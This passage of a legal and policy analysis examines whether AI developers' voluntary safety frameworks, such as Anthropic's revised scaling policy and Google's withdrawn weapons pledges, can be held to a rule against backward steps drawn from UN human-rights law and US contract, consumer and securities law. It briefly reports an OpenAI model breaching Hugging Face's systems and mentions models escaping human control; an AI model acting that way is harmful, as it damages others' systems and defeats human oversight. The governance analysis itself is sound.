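| 2. Comprehensive study of alternatives | Unknown | Anthropic discussed some alternatives but published no study of them |
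| 3. Genuine participation of those affected | Unmet | Neither the policy nor the announcement mentions any public consultation |
| 4. No discrimination | Untransferable | The commitments do not assign benefits to particular groups |
| 5. Lasting impact, acquired rights and the minimum level | Unknown | The effect depends on models that did not yet exist |
| 6. Independent review | Unmet | The board decides, after consulting the Trust |

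The first result is generous to Anthropic, because the excuse would probably fail the necessity test in the Committee's 2012 letter, since the old escape clause already dealt with reckless rivals. The justification also covers only part of the revision. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the only entry was advanced cyberattacks. Version 3.0 dropped the list. Keeping it would hardly have helped a competitor, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for dropping cyber operations. Removing the list therefore fails the test if each weakening needs its own justification.

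In its announcement, Anthropic rejected the alternative of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. Karnofsky rejected another, keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the escape clause, because staff would have had two conflicting plans in the meantime and abandoning the commitment at the last moment would look worse. An examiner would want to see what the board received before it decided, including whether anyone proposed a suspension with an end date.

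The fifth factor has three parts. The first is duration, which counts against the change because it has no end date. The second, acquired rights, hardly applies, because the public had no entitlement under the old policy comparable to a pensioner's right to a pension. The third, a minimum level of protection, applies better, because the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic kept work rather like a minimum core. But a state's minimum core protects against hunger or homelessness, and these dangers do not grow every few months. The risks from AI can, so safeguards that were adequate for the models of 2025 may be far too weak for those of 2027.

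The revision fails the test most clearly on independent review. Under version 3.0, outsiders review Risk Reports and procedures, but no outsider has to review a decision to change the policy. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Anthropic gave evaluators this access in September. That was about seven months after the revision, so they could not have reviewed it beforehand.

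Anthropic therefore passes one factor, fails two and leaves two open. If it bore the burden of proof, as a state arguably does, the open factors would count against it too. The result is uncertain because the Committee never said whether failing one or two factors means failing the whole test. Applying the criteria still helps distinguish Anthropic's fairly good reason from its poor process, most of which would have been easy to fix. Anthropic could have published a draft, invited comments for a month and asked an independent body for a written opinion.

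### A loud retreat with quiet details

Anthropic clearly announced that it had stopped making unilateral promises about the higher safety levels, but the details were harder to find. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic fully announced 28 of the 86. The other 58 were silent on the strict reading, and 27 were silent on the lenient one. In its account of the revision, Anthropic never identified some of the changes, including the loss of the list of capabilities.

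Anthropic has published a redline for five other revisions, but not for this one, the largest. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line, so a list of changed commitments would have been more useful. Anthropic had promised something close to that in version 2.2, which committed the company to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The log describes eleven groups of changes for the 2024 revision, but its entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement.

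The rules for future revisions also became looser. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 also allows publication on the day they take effect, and version 3.0 was itself published that way. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to run exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training, and to notify the US government if a model needed more than basic protections. Neither promise is in version 3.0, and the announcement does not mention them. Other documents or laws may cover some of this, but readers would have to know to look for them.

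### Weaker text and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, with only five material changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July and has the same main sections as version 3.0, including the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's public position changed more than the document's structure did. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation and set out steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

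Three of the steps are delays:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had found that they were below the standard that more capable models need.
- It limited the use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

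News reports tended to merge these. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the first two but describes the six weeks as a release delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Nolan and Gangwar, 2026) connects the six weeks to training. The pause on general release has no fixed length.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan.

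These steps are evidence against the simplest fear about version 3.0, that a company that no longer promises to pause will never do so. Anthropic held back models on its own nine months after declaring that it could not commit to the industry-wide standards alone. The release pause resembles what version 2.2 would have required, because the company judged its safeguards inadequate and waited.

The steps also weaken the competitor excuse, at least for short delays. Anthropic evidently thought it could wait, and investors seemed to agree, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. But a six-week delay that imposed such a small burden is little evidence of whether Anthropic, or anyone else, would accept the pause of years that Karnofsky thought might be needed to meet the old policy's highest standards.

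A single episode also cannot show what would have happened under the old text. Anthropic might have paused earlier or for longer. If Karnofsky was right about the incentives, it might instead have been slower to admit that its classifiers were inadequate, because the admission would have forced it to stop.

Version 3.0 was what would be called normative retrogression if a state did it, meaning that the written rules became weaker. Anthropic's conduct in November is some evidence against empirical retrogression, meaning a decline in practice. Anthropic would still have to justify the weaker text, because it can end its good conduct whenever it likes. Amodei hopes to "formalize" the new steps over time, which means they began as decisions rather than commitments. If Anthropic resumed general release before its classifiers reached the standard it now thinks necessary, version 3.0 would require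 it to discuss the risks publicly. It would have to wait only if its protections fell below the ASL-3 level or one of the two situations in the appendix applied.

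## Whether a rule for states can apply to companies

Anthropic had no duty to pass the test set by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, because the Covenant places its duties on states. Article 2(1) begins with "Each State Party", and the Committee's *CESCR General Comment No. 3* (1990) describes the obligations as ones that states undertake and often need legislation to meet. A company cannot pass laws or raise taxes, so it could not do much of what the treaty requires. The preamble also refers to individuals' responsibility to strive for the rights, but a preamble explains a treaty's purpose and creates no duties of its own, and the Committee can examine only states. The argument's third premise, that the rule applies to companies, therefore needs some other basis.

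### The duty to protect people from companies

*General comment No. 24 (2017) on State obligations under the International Covenant* (2017) explains what the Covenant means for companies. The Committee addressed the comment to states and wrote that the comment dealt with companies only indirectly. A state must prevent companies from infringing Covenant rights. It must pass laws that require companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how their work could violate people's rights, reducing those risks, and accounting for any harm. It should consider penalties for companies that fail to take care, and it must give victims an effective remedy. These duties also cover harm that a company based in the state does abroad.

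The Committee listed three situations in which a state may be directly responsible for what a company does. The company may be acting on the state's instructions or under its control, it may be exercising governmental authority, or the state may have adopted the company's conduct as its own. A developer that builds a model to a defence ministry's specifications might fall under the first. But in all three, the developer itself still has no obligations to the Committee.

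Victims can sue companies directly in some countries. The Committee wants them to be able to sue under the Covenant where national law treats it as binding on private parties, and under domestic legislation elsewhere. One of its examples is *Daniels v. Scribante* (2017), in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that a property owner had positive duties to ensure an occupier's secure tenure in dignified conditions. Human rights duties can therefore bind private parties, but they do so through national law, which varies by country.

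### Where the developers are based

Nine of the twelve developers with safety frameworks are American or, like Google DeepMind, belong to an American company. The United States signed the Covenant on 5 October 1977, according to the *United States of America Ratification History*, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights still lists it as having signed but not ratified. President Carter sent the treaty to the Senate, which never approved it. Some opponents have argued that its provisions amount to "socialism", according to CSIS's *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?* Because the United States has not ratified the Covenant, the Committee does not review it, and Congress could repeal all its AI safety laws without having to justify the repeal under the Covenant.

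The United Kingdom ratified the Covenant on 20 May 1976, according to the *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland Ratification History*, and China is also a party. The Committee can review both countries, but neither lets individuals bring complaints to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* shows no signature or ratification by the United Kingdom, and it does not list China, the United States, Canada, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. The other three developers are based in the last three of these countries. France has accepted complaints since 2015 and Germany since 2023, but none of the twelve developers has its headquarters in either country. Nobody could therefore bring a case like *Ben Djazia* against any of these developers' home states.

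The Committee's best opportunity is in the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In the Committee's view, a state may regulate any company that has its principal place of business on its territory, so the Committee could ask the British government how it protects people from DeepMind's models. But it would ask during a periodic review, and those reviews tend to come years late.

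### From a repealed law to a backward step

The Covenant could still protect AI safety indirectly, by making it harder for a state to repeal its own safety laws. Suppose the British Parliament passes a law that requires developers to test their models for help with biological weapons before release, and repeals it five years later. The argument against the repeal has four steps:

1. The state gave people legal protection from dangerous AI models.
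2. The protection serves a Covenant right, such as the right to health.
3. The state deliberately repealed it.
4. The repeal lowered the level of protection already reached, so the state must justify it.

Reading the statute book is enough to settle steps 1 and 3, at least if "deliberately" means only that Parliament repealed the law on purpose. But step 1 excludes states that never pass such a law. They may be breaching their duty to protect people from companies, but they have not taken a backward step.

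*General comment No. 24* gives some support to Step 2. The Committee gives "lowering the criteria for approving new medicines" as one example of a state failing to protect people. Those criteria protect people from drugs that almost nobody has taken yet, so a precaution against future harm can serve the right to health. The Committee also considers it enough that a company's conduct will foreseeably lead to abuses.

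But regulators can foresee the harm from a badly tested drug because earlier drugs have hurt people. The Committee likewise singled out mining and oil projects for particular care because their risks are well documented. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. A law against AI-assisted hacking would be easier to defend, since one of OpenAI's models has already breached Hugging Face's systems. A complainant would still have to connect such breaches to health, perhaps through attacks on hospitals. A law against models escaping human control would be the hardest to fit into the right to health.

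Step 4 raises the question of whether the level a state has reached includes protection from a disaster that has never happened. If the level consists of legal guarantees, the repeal lowers it on the day it takes effect, but if it consists of people's actual health, the repeal doesn't lower it immediately and may never do so.

Suppose that, without the law, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people, and that the law halves that chance. Repealing the law would then mean 50 more deaths a year on average. But even without the law, 99 years out of 100 would pass with no attack, so health statistics would almost never show the repeal's effect.

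It seems right to count this as part of the level reached, because people in a building with working sprinklers are better protected than people in one without them, even in years when neither building burns. But a reduction in risk is hard to prove. Nobody knows the two true probabilities, and the government could reply that the law never reduced the risk. The critic has to show that a backward step occurred, so if the Committee wanted evidence of the law's effect, many such complaints would fail before the government had to give a reason. Comparing the legal texts avoids this problem, but it treats a useless law the same as a useful one.

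If the critic gets that far, the government will find it hard to justify the repeal by citing competition. The Committee wrote in the same comment that cutting corporate tax only to attract investors encourages "a race to the bottom" and is inconsistent with a state's duties. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend the repeal just by saying it wanted developers to move to London. It would have a better argument if it could show that the tests had failed to detect dangerous models, or that another law now served the same purpose.

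Even if every step of this argument holds, the rule binds only Parliament. If Parliament keeps the law and Google DeepMind drops a commitment that the law never required, the state has not taken a backward step. A critic could complain that the United Kingdom should have made the commitment compulsory, but the remedy would be a new law, not an order that Google DeepMind restore the old text.

### What the UN expects of companies themselves

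A UN expert body once tried to close this gap by drafting norms that would have given companies the same range of human rights duties as states, directly under international law. Ruggie (2011) recalls in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* that the proposal bitterly divided businesses and human rights groups and won little support from governments. The UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it, and in 2005 asked for a special representative to start again. John Ruggie took the post and spent six years on the task.

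The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011, distinguish between a state's duty to protect people and a company's responsibility to respect their rights. That responsibility applies to every company, whether or not its government fulfils its duty, but it is an expected standard of conduct and creates no new obligations in international law. Legal liability still depends mostly on national law.

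The principles ask a company for three things:

- **A policy commitment.** The company should publish a statement, approved at its most senior level, that it will respect human rights, and reflect it in how the company operates.
- **Due diligence.** It should assess how its activities could harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and be ready to report on them.
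- **Remedy.** If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help put the harm right.

Catastrophic AI risks fit this scheme fairly well. The responsibility covers all internationally recognised rights, including those in the Covenant. Companies should first address harms that would be most severe or impossible to reverse. A developer that took the principles seriously could treat its safety framework as part of its due diligence.

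None of the principles forbids a company to withdraw a commitment or makes an earlier policy the baseline for a later one. But Ruggie expects companies to assess their effect on human rights before major changes, such as a "policy change". They should draw on expert advice and consult meaningfully with people who might be affected. These steps resemble the Committee's factors on alternatives and participation, and a developer would have to take some of them before weakening its framework. It could still find that the change was risky, add some other precaution and go ahead.

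Whether a company may drop a safety commitment depends largely on what the commitment was for. Under the principles, promises to *promote* human rights are optional and cannot make up for a failure to respect them. If a safety commitment is of this kind, as a promise to fund safety research at universities seems to be, the company may presumably drop it. If the commitment is how the company avoids harming people, as a promise not to release a model that helps people make weapons seems to be, dropping it without a substitute would conflict with the responsibility to respect human rights. Even then, the principles require the company to prevent the harm but let it choose another way to do so.

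### Google's withdrawn pledges

Google tested how far these expectations reach in February 2025, when it removed two well-known pledges. In 2018, Google had published a set of AI principles, which it called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. It listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm
2. weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people
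3. surveillance that breaks international norms
4. technologies built for purposes that conflict with international law or human rights principles

Google did warn that it might change its approach as it learned, and its *AI Principles* added that "this list may evolve".

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with a version that had no such list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported the removal after comparing the new page with screenshots of the old one. When the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

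That post, Google's *Responsible AI*, announced that Google was updating its principles "to focus on three core tenets", so readers knew that something had changed. By Zhu's test, dropping the bans would still count as silent, because the post does not identify them. Google gave general reasons, including that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that "supports national security". The same post announced version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, so Google published new safety rules on the day it dropped older ones.

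In 2018, Google allowed itself to weigh benefits against risks only for the first item on the list, technologies that might cause overall harm, and banned the other three outright. It now weighs benefits against risks for each piece of work, so a weapons project could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Google also promises to "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That promise may rule out some of the same projects, but outsiders can't check whether Google is keeping it as easily as they could with a ban.

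| What the Guiding Principles ask for | What Google's announcement contained |
|---|---|
| An assessment of the effect on human rights before a major policy change | No mention of one |
| Consultation with people who might be affected | No mention of any |
| Enough information to judge how the company deals with its effects on people | General reasons, and nothing about the bans |
| Help for anyone the company has harmed | Nothing, but dropping a pledge does not by itself harm anyone |
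| Keeping an earlier commitment | Not something the principles ask for |

Google may have carried out an assessment without publishing it, so the first three rows support at most a complaint about how Google made the change. They would not have required Google to keep either pledge.

The critics' own arguments reflect this. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) cites the Guiding Principles, but only for the general point that all companies must respect human rights. It concludes that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) argues that Google "needs to justify this change in policy" and explain what safeguards it will adopt. The Committee asks much the same of a state that takes a backward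 step. But the center bases its demand on the view that Google should maintain its credibility as a leader in responsible AI, and Google can decide for itself how much that credibility matters.

Google's old pledges were useful even without legal force. Human Rights Watch notes that it is unclear how closely the company followed them, but that workers could cite them when they objected to a project. An engineer who once only had to point to the pledges to oppose a weapons contract now has to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits.

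### Borrowing the rule without its authority

Someone who wants to restrain developers can accept that the rule does not legally bind companies and still argue that it is worth copying. A developer could adopt the structure of non-retrogression in its own safety framework, investors could ask for it, or a legislature could enact it.

The Committee offers some support for applying one part of this structure to companies. In *General comment No. 24*, it wrote that shifting the burden of proof may be justified when a company alone knows the relevant facts. It was discussing lawsuits by people whose rights a company had allegedly violated, so the passage doesn't cover changes of policy. But AI developers also know relevant facts that their critics don't.

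The rule loses three things when it is applied to companies. One is the obligation to explain a backward step. A state that ratified the Covenant agreed to explain itself to the Committee, and it looks bad if it refuses. Google made no such agreement, so it could admit taking a backward step and still decline to discuss it.

The borrowed rule also has no obvious claimant. Ben Djazia could bring a complaint against Spain because he had a right to housing and had lost his home. Weakening a safety commitment slightly raises a risk for almost everyone, but nobody can show that they have lost something they were entitled to. A legislature would have to decide who may bring a challenge.

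Finally, applying the rule to companies means losing a shared view of which goods matter most. The Committee can ask a government whether a cut protected something more urgent, because the Covenant lists the rights and commits the state to all of them. A developer that weakens a safeguard may cite its research budget, its customers or its country's security, and there is no agreed list of how much each should count. Anyone applying the rule to developers would have to write one, and the failure of the earlier UN norms suggests how hard it is to get companies and human rights groups to agree on one.

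In a report a year after the revision, Google (2026) said only that it had updated its principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". A government that gave the Committee such a general answer would not have met its burden of proof.

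## Whether a company is bound by a safety promise it made on its own

A company's own safety promise might bind it even if no human rights rule does. This is the argument's fourth premise. The obvious objection is that a developer writes its safety framework alone, gets nothing in return, and can change it without anyone's consent. But the fact that a promise is unilateral doesn't settle whether others can enforce it, and international law has a well-known example of a unilateral promise that was binding.

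### France's promise to stop testing

In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear and ignored the Court's interim order against tests that spread fallout. In June 1974, the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming summer's tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last in the atmosphere, because France was ready to test underground. New Zealand saw the phrase as an escape clause and continued its case. Over the next four months, the French president and ministers repeated the announcement without the phrase. When someone pointed out the omission to the defence minister, he acknowledged it.

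In *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)*, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests together bound it. A state is bound by a public declaration it intends to be binding, even if it receives nothing in return and no other state accepts or replies. France therefore could not claim an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

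France never tested in the atmosphere again, although it may have kept its word only because it no longer needed such tests. The judgment was also convenient for the Court, which could close the case without ruling on whether the tests had been lawful. The Court reads such promises narrowly. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand returned to the Court and lost, because the earlier judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

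The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body that codifies international law, drew general principles for states from the judgment. A declaration creates an obligation if someone with authority to bind the state makes it publicly, shows an intention to be bound, and uses clear and specific terms. If the scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails. The state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on the declaration's terms on revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

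### A promise that its author may revise

These principles apply only to states, but they can be used to test whether a safety framework is the kind of promise that could be binding. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes close to meeting that test. Anthropic published it with its board's approval and called it a public promise, and the statement "we will delete model weights" is as specific as anything the French ministers said.

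It is difficult to show that Anthropic intended its safety policy to be legally binding. Anthropic reserved the power to revise the policy and included an escape clause about reckless competitors. Gallagher notes that shortly before a California law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. A company that leaves its more detailed commitments out of the document it writes for the law presumably doesn't intend those commitments to have legal force.

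A promise can still bind a company that has reserved the right to revise it. A gym may reserve the right to change its opening hours next month and still owe its members the hours it advertises today. Similarly, a framework could bind a developer until the developer changes it. xAI would then have had to change its limit on lying before releasing a coding model that exceeded it, unless it could show that the limit didn't cover coding models. Outsiders would have seen the change before the release.

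The premise therefore combines a weaker claim, that a developer must follow the current version of its framework, with a stronger one, that it may not weaken that version without a good reason. The comparison with non-retrogression needs the stronger claim, which is the one a developer undermines most by reserving the right to revise its framework.

The Commission's factors give mixed results for Anthropic's replacement of version 2.2. The policy provided for revision, which favours Anthropic. Reliance is harder to judge, since some staff may have joined because of the promise to pause. On changed circumstances, the Commission refers to the strict rule for treaties, which generally requires a change that the parties did not foresee. Anthropic had foreseen careless rivals, since it wrote the escape clause about them. On balance, the revision was probably not arbitrary, because Anthropic had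 reserved the power to revise and explained its reasons at length. OpenAI would find it harder to defend dropping its commitment on access for outside researchers, because its changelog did not mention the removal.

### Contract and reliance

Whether a company is bound by its own safety promise depends on national law. Most of the developers are American, so the table gives a simplified summary of the main ways US law can hold a company to such a promise.

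| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, acceptance, something given in exchange, and a breach | The other party, and sometimes a person the contract was meant to benefit | The public gives nothing in exchange |
| Promissory estoppel | A promise the company should have expected people to act on, reasonable reliance, and injustice unless a court enforces it | Whoever relied on it | The framework warns that it may change |
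| Section 5 of the FTC Act | A practice that misleads consumers on something that matters to them, or that unfairly injures them | The Federal Trade Commission | The law protects consumers, not bystanders |
| Securities fraud | A misleading statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, which they relied on and which cost them money | People who bought or sold the shares; the securities regulator | The loss that counts is financial |
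| Undertaking to an attorney general | An agreed term and a breach of it | The attorney general | It covers only what the attorney general obtained |

A company's public promise can become a contract with anyone who does what the company asks in return. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both, and in 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. Her use of the smoke ball counted as giving something in exchange. A developer that publishes a safety framework asks nothing of the public in return, so an ordinary member of the public has no contract to enforce.

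Customers can make a developer's safety promise binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital group buying access to a model could require the developer to follow its own safety framework, as it stood on the day they signed, for three years. The hospitals could then sue if the developer switched to a weaker version. They could also give up the clause in exchange for a discount, and nobody else would have a say.

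Employees may have a better argument than the public, because their work can count as what they gave in exchange for the promise. *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), decided by the California Supreme Court, concerned a telephone company that wrote its own policy of finding new posts for managers whose jobs it cut, then later ended it. Because the policy had no fixed end date, the court allowed the company to end it, provided that the company had kept it for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice, and left intact any benefits already earned. This is a modest rule against backward steps for a company's own policy. It limits how a company can withdraw a promise but does not require a good reason for doing so. The policy also concerned the employees' own job security, and a court might not extend the rule to a promise about protecting the world from catastrophe.

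Promissory estoppel helps people who acted on a promise without having a contract. Suppose an engineer turned down a job paying $100,000 a year more because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's lawyers would question whether that reliance was reasonable, given the escape clause and the company's power to revise the promise. Even if the engineer won, a court would be more likely to award money than to order Anthropic to restore the promise. Google DeepMind is less exposed because in England the doctrine can normally be used only as a defence.

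Governments might have the strongest claim to have relied on the frameworks, if they postponed legislation because developers had promised to regulate themselves. But they would have little need to go to court, since the legislature could still pass the law.

The lack of anything in exchange for a safety promise is an obstacle partly because of how developers choose to make the promise. Under English law, a company can bind itself without getting anything in return if it makes the promise in a deed, a document that meets certain formal requirements. A developer that wanted its commitments to be legally binding could use a deed and name a body with the right to enforce it. Developers have instead published their frameworks as ordinary policies.

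### The rule on changed privacy policies

The closest existing rule against quietly weakening a promise concerns customers' data. It comes from a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses.

Gateway promised parents in its privacy policy that it would not rent out their personal information without their consent, and that it would notify them of any material change in its practices. In April 2003, it began renting their names, addresses and purchase histories to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. In June, it posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' details, without indicating that anything had changed. Until about 1 July, it continued to rent out information it had collected under the old policy.

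The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004) contains three charges:

- Gateway's original promises were false, because it was renting out the information.
- It acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one.
- It deceived customers by promising to notify them of changes and then not doing so.

Critics of AI developers make the same three complaints when a developer acts against its current framework, weakens the framework, or does so quietly.

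Gateway settled without admitting a violation. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required it to get customers' express consent before applying any future material change to information it already held. The order lasted twenty years and also required Gateway to pay the government $4,608, about what it had earned from the rentals.

In February 2024, the FTC applied the idea to AI companies in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) reproduces the main warning, that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data more freely, for instance to train AI, and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. VentureBeat quotes a broader warning that a firm risks breaking the law if it "reneges on its user privacy commitments".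 However, a blog post creates no new duty, and the agency's priorities have since changed. According to Gizmodo, the FTC deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most written under its previous chair, Lina Khan.

### Why bystanders get less protection than customers

Parents had relied on the old promise when they gave Gateway information, so the FTC could require Gateway to keep the promise for that information. The order allowed Gateway to adopt a weaker policy for future customers.

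Applied to AI, the Gateway rule would make a developer keep its old safeguards on models it had already released but let it promise less for the next ones. Anthropic's version 3.0 would largely comply, because Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. But a safety framework is meant to deal with future models more dangerous than current ones, and the rule would not preserve a developer's promises about those.

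Consent is another problem. Gateway could email its customers to ask for theirs, but a developer that wants to relax its safeguards against biological weapons cannot ask everyone an epidemic might reach. Even if it could, it would have to give some weight to a single refusal.

A practice is legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Harm to bystanders easily meets the avoidance requirement, since nobody can opt out of an epidemic. The other requirements are harder to meet, because many bystanders are not the developer's consumers, and a slightly higher chance of a disaster that may never happen is difficult to present as likely injury.

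The charge about notice is easier to apply to AI developers, because it depended on Gateway's promise to notify customers and not on the data. The FTC could argue that Anthropic's promise of a changelog was misleading because the entry for version 3.0 was two sentences long. Anthropic would reply that the entry links to a long announcement, and that few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's changelog. That second point is stronger for a developer that sells its models on price than for one that advertises its caution.

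Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sometimes sue under state laws. California's once let almost anyone sue. Marc Kasky, an activist who had lost nothing himself, used it to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2004, California's voters changed the law to require that a private claimant have lost money or property, so merely facing a greater risk is not enough.

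### Misleading investors

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so investors can sue if it misleads them. Investors could already sue Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google's parent company on the same grounds. These lawsuits matter more for Anthropic because AI is its whole business.

The main federal anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements and half-truths. A developer that tells investors it tests every model before release, knowing that it doesn't, clearly risks liability. A promise about the future can be fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it, but not if the company meant it and later changed its mind. The rule therefore does little to stop a company from weakening a commitment it made honestly. People who bought shares in a public offering have an easier claim over false statements in the offering documents, because they don't have to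 prove that the company knew the statements were false.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure omissions do not violate the part of the US securities-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, although half-truths do. A developer that publishes no changelog may therefore be less exposed to liability under that part of the rule than one that lists twelve changes and leaves out an important thirteenth. This could discourage developers from explaining their revisions.

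Securities claims also compensate the wrong people. Suppose an investor buys a developer's shares at $100, and the price drops to $80 on news that the company secretly abandoned a safeguard. The investor can claim up to $20 a share. A hospital whose computers were disabled by hackers using the model without that safeguard can claim nothing under securities law. And if investors expect a weaker commitment to speed up releases, the share price may rise when they hear of it, leaving them with no loss to claim.

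An investor's lawsuit can still reveal who proposed a change to a safety promise and why, because the company normally has to hand over internal documents if the case survives the early stages. A developer that expects this has some incentive to record good reasons for a change.

### OpenAI's agreement with two states

OpenAI has made more enforceable promises. In 2025, it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, under the control of its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed this because they oversee nonprofits connected to their states, and they obtained concessions in exchange for not doing so. The concessions to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October and the attorney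 general entered into on behalf of the people of California. Those to Delaware are in a separate statement of no objection.

Unlike a safety framework, this arrangement gave OpenAI something in return for its promises and lets an official act for the people those promises protect. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* explains that the Delaware attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". A bystander who could not bring a case alone therefore has a representative, at least in principle.

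Campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) count 20 concessions. The one they consider most important requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit also keeps the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

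These concessions cover who makes OpenAI's safety decisions and what those people may consider. They do not prevent OpenAI from changing its Preparedness Framework. Revising a threshold in the framework is probably not a change in corporate governance, so OpenAI could do it without giving notice.

The duty to consider only the mission could still matter when OpenAI weakens a safety commitment. If OpenAI used its marginal-risk clause to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, an attorney general could ask whether the directors acted for humanity's benefit or to protect revenue. The directors would be asked to justify the change against a standard, but a loose one, since they can nearly always describe staying competitive as good for the mission.

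The effect of these powers depends largely on whether anyone uses them. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. An attorney general can also choose not to act, and members of the public cannot force one to. The agreement covers only OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a nonprofit parent whose restructuring gave a state similar leverage.

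### What the signatories promised in Seoul and Paris

Unlike a framework, an international pledge is signed by many companies together and witnessed by governments, but it can still be voluntary. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) begins by calling the commitments voluntary. Each of the sixteen original signatories nevertheless made firm promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

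The Seoul pledge also comes closest of any of these pledges to a duty to justify a revision. It says the companies' approaches "may evolve", but the signatories promised to be open about changes and to give their reasons in public updates. Anthropic plainly did so for version 3.0. xAI, which also signed, did not explain any of its four revisions, so it appears to have broken the promise, unless publishing the new text is enough to satisfy it.

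The signatories also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". xAI's old limit on lying met that standard, but its replacement and Google DeepMind's reworded threshold for AI research are so vague that they hardly meet it.

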